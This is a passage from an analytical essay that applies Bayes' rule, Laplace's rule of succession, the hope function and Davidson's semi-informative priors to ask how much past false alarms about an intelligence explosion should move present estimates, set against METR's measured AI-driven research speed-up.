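This calculation is rough because it assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. The loop is weaker than the table suggests if a single leap in the quality of coding agents has raised the pace temporarily, and stronger if most of the follow-on gains have yet to arrive. The loop could also strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other material.

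Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding makes compounding more credible than Naam thought in September, but one year at a higher pace does not establish it.

### Can anyone check AI research automatically?

AI systems have improved fastest at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right. AI should soon become very good at AI research if its results can be checked the same way, but progress may be slower if the work depends on taste and judgement that nobody can score.

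Dwarkesh Patel takes up this question in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026). Cindy Wu had objected that someone has to define a measure before an AI system can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague idea such as intelligence into a score that a system can't cheat.

Patel replies that AI research already has good measures. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, researchers measure how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Patel also proposes tests that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on one task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it proved just as useful for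 generating images.

Wu also argued that better measures need better data, which may require experts from many fields. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, and machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other subject.

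These replies are good for pre-training but weaker for the later stages of training, where developers try to make a model useful for work that has no answer key. An automatic score can also be expensive if a company has to train a large model to obtain it. And none of the proposed tests identifies which idea is worth trying next. OpenAI's researchers still mostly make that kind of decision themselves.

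Patel concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, including video editing. The claim is that AI which excels only at AI research would soon produce systems with broader abilities, with as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. METR's finding is consistent with the early part of that scenario, but it too concerns well-specified tasks, so we can't infer from it whether the rest will follow.

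### How early could an observer tell?

Even if an explosion had begun, its early stages would look much like ordinary exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell the two apart. In their model, software improves through separate advances, which arrive at a constant average rate under steady exponential growth. In an explosion, each advance makes the next arrive slightly sooner. Chance also affects the timing, so a few quick advances in a row don't prove that an explosion has begun.

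They found that the number of advances an observer must see is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each advance raises the rate of the next, and z depends on how much risk of error the observer accepts. For a 5 per cent risk, z is 1.645 and the numerator is about 3.2. The observer has to wait longer if the acceleration is weaker, but not in proportion. If ℓ is one-eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many advances.

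With the exponents that Li and colleagues use for illustration, an advance that improves software by 1 per cent raises the rate of the next by about 0.39 per cent. The observer then needs about 129 advances. By then software is 3.6 times better, and on average 6.6 of the 16.7 months before the singularity have passed. If each advance improves software by 10 per cent, the observer needs only 29, but by then software is about 16 times better and roughly 11 of 17 months have passed.

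This observer sees each advance when it happens, and knows the original rate and how strong an acceleration to look for. Real observers see only model releases and test scores, a few times a year and often late. A large part of an explosion could therefore be over before anyone could reliably distinguish it from steady growth. Neither a lack of clear acceleration nor a few fast months is strong evidence about whether an explosion has begun.

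METR's task was somewhat easier, because it compared average speeds before and after a date. Its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a constant pace, given the assumptions behind its main estimate. But this comparison can't distinguish a sudden step to a new, steady pace from a continuing acceleration.

### What to expect before an explosion and before a false alarm

Such a step happened recently. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. It seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People devised those models, and a good human idea can speed up progress whether or not a feedback loop follows. The table sorts some possible observations by how well they distinguish an explosion from progress that speeds up and then levels off.

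| Observation | Before a real explosion | Before a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent researchers say an explosion is near | Expected | Expected |
| AI writes most of the code at AI companies | Expected | Expected |
| Researchers report that AI makes them much faster | Expected | Expected |
| Measured progress doubles in pace within a year | Expected at some point | Possible |
| AI chooses research directions with little human correction | Expected | Unlikely |
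| The speed-up extends to tasks without clear answers | Expected | Less likely |
| The pace keeps rising while staff and chips grow as before | Expected | Very unlikely |

The first four have happened, at least at Anthropic. The others either have not happened, or nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and often have to correct the agents on longer tasks.

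METR's finding still separates the present from the earlier alarms. When Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, no AI system was doing a noticeable share of AI research, and the expert systems of the 1980s configured computer orders but did not design better expert systems. Those false alarms lacked a measured speed-up caused mostly by AI, which an explosion requires. Such a speed-up might also precede a new kind of false alarm, in which AI makes research a few times faster but then the pace stops increasing.

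Another year of measurements would help distinguish these possibilities. If the loop's strength is about 0.4 and stays there, AI should keep Anthropic's progress at roughly 1.7 times the old pace. If AI instead raised progress to 3.4 times the old pace by late 2027, with human staff and chips growing only as fast as before, the same formula would give a strength of about 0.7. That would still be below the threshold, but it would mean the loop was getting stronger as AI took over more of the work.

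## How far should a run of misses move an estimate?

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

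The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the credence should not change.

Suppose the student's flatmate thinks the student is equally likely to be a punctual writer, who finishes 80 per cent of her essays on time, or a slow one, who finishes 20 per cent on time. A late essay is four times as probable if she is slow, so after one, the odds that she is slow rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second late essay multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if one broken laptop delayed both essays, the second adds almost no evidence, and the flatmate should stay about 80 per cent confident that the student is slow.

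### Three misses or ninety-five?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for runs like this. Imagine a series of trials that all have the same chance of success, and suppose that at the start every value of that chance seems equally plausible. After n trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Hanson counts about three bursts of alarm before the present one. If each burst counts as one miss, the next alarm has a 1 in 5 (20 per cent) chance of proving right. If we count all 95 dated forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection as separate misses, the chance falls to 1 in 97, or about 1 per cent. Only 15 of those forecasts had failed by 2012, however, and 15 misses give 6 per cent. The estimate therefore varies about twentyfold depending on what we count.

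Freitas-Groff faced the same difficulty with threatening inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. The estimated chance that the next one will is 6.3 per cent if each broad category of invention counts once, and 0.6 per cent if each invention counts separately. Freitas-Groff also calculated that the chance could be as high as 49 per cent for categories, or 5.5 per cent for single inventions, before the probability of a record with no extinctions fell below 1 in 100.

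The smaller count is more accurate for forecasts of runaway progress, because Laplace's rule requires the trials to be independent given the chance of success, and many of these forecasters belonged to the same few circles.

Even so, 20 per cent is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance. Few people in the 1930s would have given the first burst of worry about automation an even chance of being right.

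### What four misses can show

Bayes' rule can also compare two particular views about alarms. Good, Simon, Minsky in 1967 and the disputed *Life* quotation were all too early, so let us count four misses and treat them as independent, which favours the sceptic. One person thinks each alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and another thinks the chance is 2 per cent. The probability of four misses in a row is

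- 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, if the chance is 20 per cent
- 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent, if the chance is 2 per cent

The record is therefore 2.25 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on the other. Someone who began with equal credence in the two views should now give the sceptic's view 69 per cent. Their probability that the next alarm will be right, averaged over both views, falls from 11 to 7.5 per cent, which is a real but modest change. It would take twelve independent misses to make the record ten times as probable on the sceptic's view.

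The misses count much more heavily against the view that most alarms are right. If each alarm had a 70 per cent chance of being right, four misses in a row would happen less than once in a hundred times, so they are over 100 times as probable if the chance is 2 per cent. But the misses are very weak evidence for a chance of 0.1 per cent over one of 2 per cent. They are only 1.08 times as probable at the lower figure, so a sceptic who prefers it needs some other reason.

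Each independent miss multiplies the odds in favour of the 2 per cent view by 1.225. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 7.6, and 95 by more than 200 million, which would settle the question. But if ten people repeat one forecaster's date, all their forecasts fail whenever the original does, so the whole group's misses multiply the odds by 1.225 only once.

### The next shout of "wolf"

Most people who hear an alarm about AI can't check the reasoning behind it, so they have to treat it as testimony. To weigh it, they need to know how often people raise such alarms when no explosion is coming.

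Suppose a listener gives a 5 per cent credence to an explosion in the coming decade, and thinks that if one were coming, there would be a 90 per cent chance of a prominent alarm beforehand. If f is the chance of an alarm in a decade when no explosion is coming, her credence after hearing one should be

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × f)

| Chance of a false alarm (f) | Credence after an alarm | Credence if nobody raises one |
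| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 33% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

Hanson's figure of one burst about every three decades suggests that f is near 33 per cent. An alarm would then raise her credence from 5 to 12 per cent. If false alarms were much more frequent, an alarm would hardly raise her credence.

In every row, the alarm leaves her credence at 5 per cent or above. The villagers in Aesop's fable had good reason to stop running when the boy shouted, but his earlier lies were no evidence that the hills were free of wolves. Past false alarms can likewise remove the rise in credence that a new alarm would have caused. A new alarm would count against an explosion only if alarms were more likely when no explosion was coming, for example because companies made their boldest claims when progress was slowing and they needed money. The list of past misses doesn't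 show that they do.

The third column matters too. Silence is reassuring where false alarms are rare, but if people sound the alarm in nearly every decade, neither an alarm nor its absence is informative, and the listener has to look at the evidence herself. Once she has, she should mostly stop counting alarms as evidence. For example, someone who has read METR's assessment of Anthropic learns little more from a forecaster who raises the alarm because of that assessment.

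### Losing hope while growing nervous

Raphael Falk, a geneticist at the Hebrew University, was examining fruit flies one morning while he waited for a call from his dean, who had said he might ring between ten and eleven. Falk had to put each bottle of flies to sleep with ether before he could inspect them, and if he had to stop to answer the phone, they would wake up and fly away. By half past ten he thought it less and less likely that the dean would call at all, but he also grew more and more nervous about starting the next bottle.

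A run of misses can lower the chance that a search will ever succeed while raising the chance that the next attempt will. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) show this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After a searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80 to 67 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10 to 17 per cent, because the remaining probability is spread over four drawers instead of eight.

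If L is the starting probability that the thing is there at all, n is the number of places and i is the number already searched, then

chance that it is in any remaining place = L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL)

chance that it is in the next place = L ÷ (n − iL)

For an intelligence explosion, the places to search are decades. Suppose that in 1965, when Good's article appeared, someone gave a 50 per cent chance to an explosion ever happening and spread that probability evenly over the eight decades to 2045.

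| Decades without an explosion | Chance that it ever happens | Chance in the next decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 8% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 11% | 11% |

El Louadi's sixty years without an explosion can support two conclusions. Sceptics are right that an explosion now looks much less likely overall than it did in 1965, but the next ten years also warrant more worry than the first ten did.

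The rise in the last column depends on the assumption that an explosion must come by 2045 if it comes at all. Laplace's rule has no such deadline, so its estimate for the next trial falls after every miss. The hope function suits a search through a known number of places. Unless there is independent evidence that only a few steps remain, building a machine that can do AI research is more like making repeated attempts at something of unknown difficulty, for which Laplace's rule is better suited.

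The starting figure also matters. Falk and colleagues discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Because he starts at 100 per cent, finding empty busts cannot lower his confidence that the pearl is in one of the others. Holmes finds it in the last bust, but a forecaster who was equally certain of an intelligence explosion would never lower their estimate after a missed date.

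### Davidson's estimate for human-level AI

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, developed this kind of reasoning into a full forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into the research and whether anyone has built human-level AI, meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. She learns nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability she should give to human-level AI arriving by the end of 2036.

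After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance she gave to success in the first year. The larger v is, the more firmly she held that opinion and the more slowly she changes her mind. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes and mostly sets it to 1.

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year chance becomes 99 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a modification to address such problems. Davidson addresses them by choosing a more sensible first-year chance together with the length of the trial.

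Davidson used several reference classes to estimate that first-year chance. Eleven large scientific and technological efforts that succeeded took a median of 75 years. A notable mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Developments that transformed work and society were rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

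The table shows how 64 years of failure, up to the end of 2020, change each starting point.

| First-year chance | Yearly chance after 64 misses | Chance by the end of 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

After 64 failures, someone who began at 1 in 2 has to cut her estimate thirty-three-fold, while someone who began at 1 in 300 cuts hers by less than a fifth, because she never expected success so soon. The failures barely affect the lowest figure in the last column. Davidson concludes that they should restrain confidence in very early dates, but can't justify a very low probability for 2036. Anyone who gives a figure far below 5 per cent must have thought from the start that the task would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

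Long failure likewise suggests that human-level AI is impossible mainly to people who thought it would be easy to build. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 per cent chance that it was impossible. By 2020 she should have raised that to 23 per cent if she had thought that, assuming it was possible, the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, but to 67 per cent if she had thought it was 1 in 10.

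Davidson also counted effort in other ways, since a year should count for more when many people work on AI with powerful computers. If a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years that researchers have worked, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If it is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system, the estimate is 15 per cent. Combining all three approaches, with some weight on success being impossible, gives 8 per cent, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. Ruling out success before the end of 2025 lowers the combined estimate to 4.6 per cent.

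### Criticism, and six more years

Hanson reviewed Davidson's work before publication. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that make readers dig for scattered key assumptions. The most important assumption in Davidson's work is the first-year chance, and he admits that choosing it takes highly subjective judgement.

In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, another critic argued that the dates should be earlier, because more people care about when AI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, the median such person lives only one doubling time before AI arrives, so anyone asking the question should expect it soon. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until AI arrives, and interest can also grow for years and then collapse. A person who asked the question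 in 1984 would also have concluded that AI was coming soon, but interest collapsed after the expert systems of that decade.

Davidson lists the method's main weakness as ignoring all evidence of how close researchers are to human-level AI. That weakness has become more serious. In the version that counts calendar years, the estimate has fallen slightly every year since 2020, while AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to doing much of the daily work at AI companies. If human-level AI does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 misses, and this version will give it a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving in the following ten years.

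Davidson always meant the figure as a starting point for people to adjust in light of other evidence, and he has since turned to the mechanics of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article titled "Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)". Seventy years without a success have no bearing on whether data bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion or only slow it down.

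### Attempts that could not have worked

*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains Davidson's model. One reader commented that it was obvious nonsense to give every attempt at an invention the same chance of success, and used the light bulb as an example. Thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. By the early nineteenth century, inventors could make expensive bulbs that soon burned out, and a few decades later success was nearly inevitable. On this view, the chance of success stays close to zero until the prerequisites exist, and then rises sharply.

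Another reader replied that Thomas Edison found a workable filament by trying thousands of materials. Any of them might have worked, so a constant chance of success describes his search well. Both readers have a point, because Edison's search was a short episode near the end of a long history. Assuming a constant chance may be reasonable for the years after the prerequisites are in place, but it fits the centuries before that poorly.

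Davidson's model can allow for this by changing the date from which it counts failures. For an intelligence explosion, the natural starting date is the first year in which AI systems could do nearly all the work of AI research. If that year has not yet come, there have been no trials, so n is 0 and the formula returns the chance one began with.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Take two views about what would follow once AI could do the research:

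- an explosion would follow 90 per cent of the time
- an explosion would follow 10 per cent of the time

Good's machine did not exist in 1978, so both views implied that there would be no explosion. The lack of one was equally probable on each view, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the miss should not change anyone's mind about which view is right. Even if there was a 5 per cent chance, at each of four alarms, that somebody had secretly built such a machine, four misses would favour the second view by a ratio of only 1.18.

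A real test would be a company whose AI can do all its research. Suppose several years then pass without much acceleration. That outcome has a probability of 10 per cent on the first view and 90 per cent on the second, so the ratio is 9. One such failure would count for about as much as eleven of the independent misses in the earlier comparison of 20 and 2 per cent.

If a letter has a 50 per cent chance of being in an eight-drawer desk, and the searcher knows it is too large for the first six drawers, she learns nothing by finding those six empty. The chance that it is in the desk stays at 50 per cent, with 25 per cent for each of the last two drawers. But she has to know which drawers are too small, and Good and Simon misjudged which dates were too early for AI.

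### A doubt that would rule out everything

Some sceptics want to dismiss forecasts of an intelligence explosion without estimating a probability. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in a recent video that there is no rational basis for expecting AI smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. She reasoned that anyone who could say this would already have built one.

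Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to AI. No one knows exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet, so by the same argument we should ignore all of them. We would have had to dismiss the letter about nuclear weapons that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. We would even have to dismiss economists' ordinary growth forecasts, which rely on technologies that nobody has invented yet.

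Häggström's objection is sound against Hattiangadi's argument, but not against the moderate form of the argument from false alarms. Someone who lowers her credence because four forecasts failed is using evidence, and would raise it again if the evidence changed. The objection applies only when a sceptic treats the record as a reason to disregard whatever happens next. That sceptic makes the reverse of Holmes's mistake by setting the odds to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so they stay at zero whatever the new evidence is.

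A method can also set estimates too high. Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that Davidson's approach should apply equally well to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If it gave each a high chance, we should expect many world-changing inventions every decade, and we don't see them. Davidson had considered this problem and used it to keep the first-year chance below about 1 in 100. A reasonable rule has to allow for a few technologies arriving without predicting that most will.

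### The credences people state

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey on the subject in autumn 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 300 of them rated an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at "41–60%".

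The word "could" makes the argument easy to accept. The survey's respondents gave a median chance of only 20 per cent that explosive progress would follow within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80 per cent within thirty years. Respondents as a whole gave even odds that such machines would be possible by 2047. Multiplying 50 per cent by 20 per cent gives roughly a 10 per cent chance of both by 2049, and somewhat more if the machines come early enough to leave more than two years for explosive progress.

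The table lists these figures with some others. Erdil, who co-wrote the modified version of Laplace's rule, gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026.

| Source | Claim | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2021 | Human-level AI by the end of 2036 | 8% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% |
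| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Explosive progress within two years of machines that outperform people at every task | 20% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |

These people are not all answering the same question. Only Erdil's figure is a credence in an intelligence explosion by a stated date, and Erdil does not favour early dates, with a median of 2040 for full automation. The survey's two figures assume that AI has already taken over the work. They are also uncertain, because only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and the date for even odds moved from 2047 to 2116 when the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks.

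One pattern in the survey fits the distinction between timing and what happens afterwards. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median rating of the explosion argument stayed the same as in 2016, so the news that changed the forecast gave researchers little reason to change their minds about what such machines would do.

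Past misses should similarly lower some estimates more than others. Suppose that, before considering the record, someone gives 20 per cent to an explosion by a certain date. If the four misses give a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against her forecast, her credence falls to 10 per cent. Suppose she also gives 50 per cent to the claim that an explosion would follow once AI could do the research. The ratio against that claim is at most about 1.18, so her credence in it falls no lower than about 46 per cent.

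A sceptic should lower an estimate for past failed forecasts only once. Erdil presumably knew about those forecasts before giving a figure of 20 per cent, so a sceptic who halves that figure because of them is probably counting the same misses twice.
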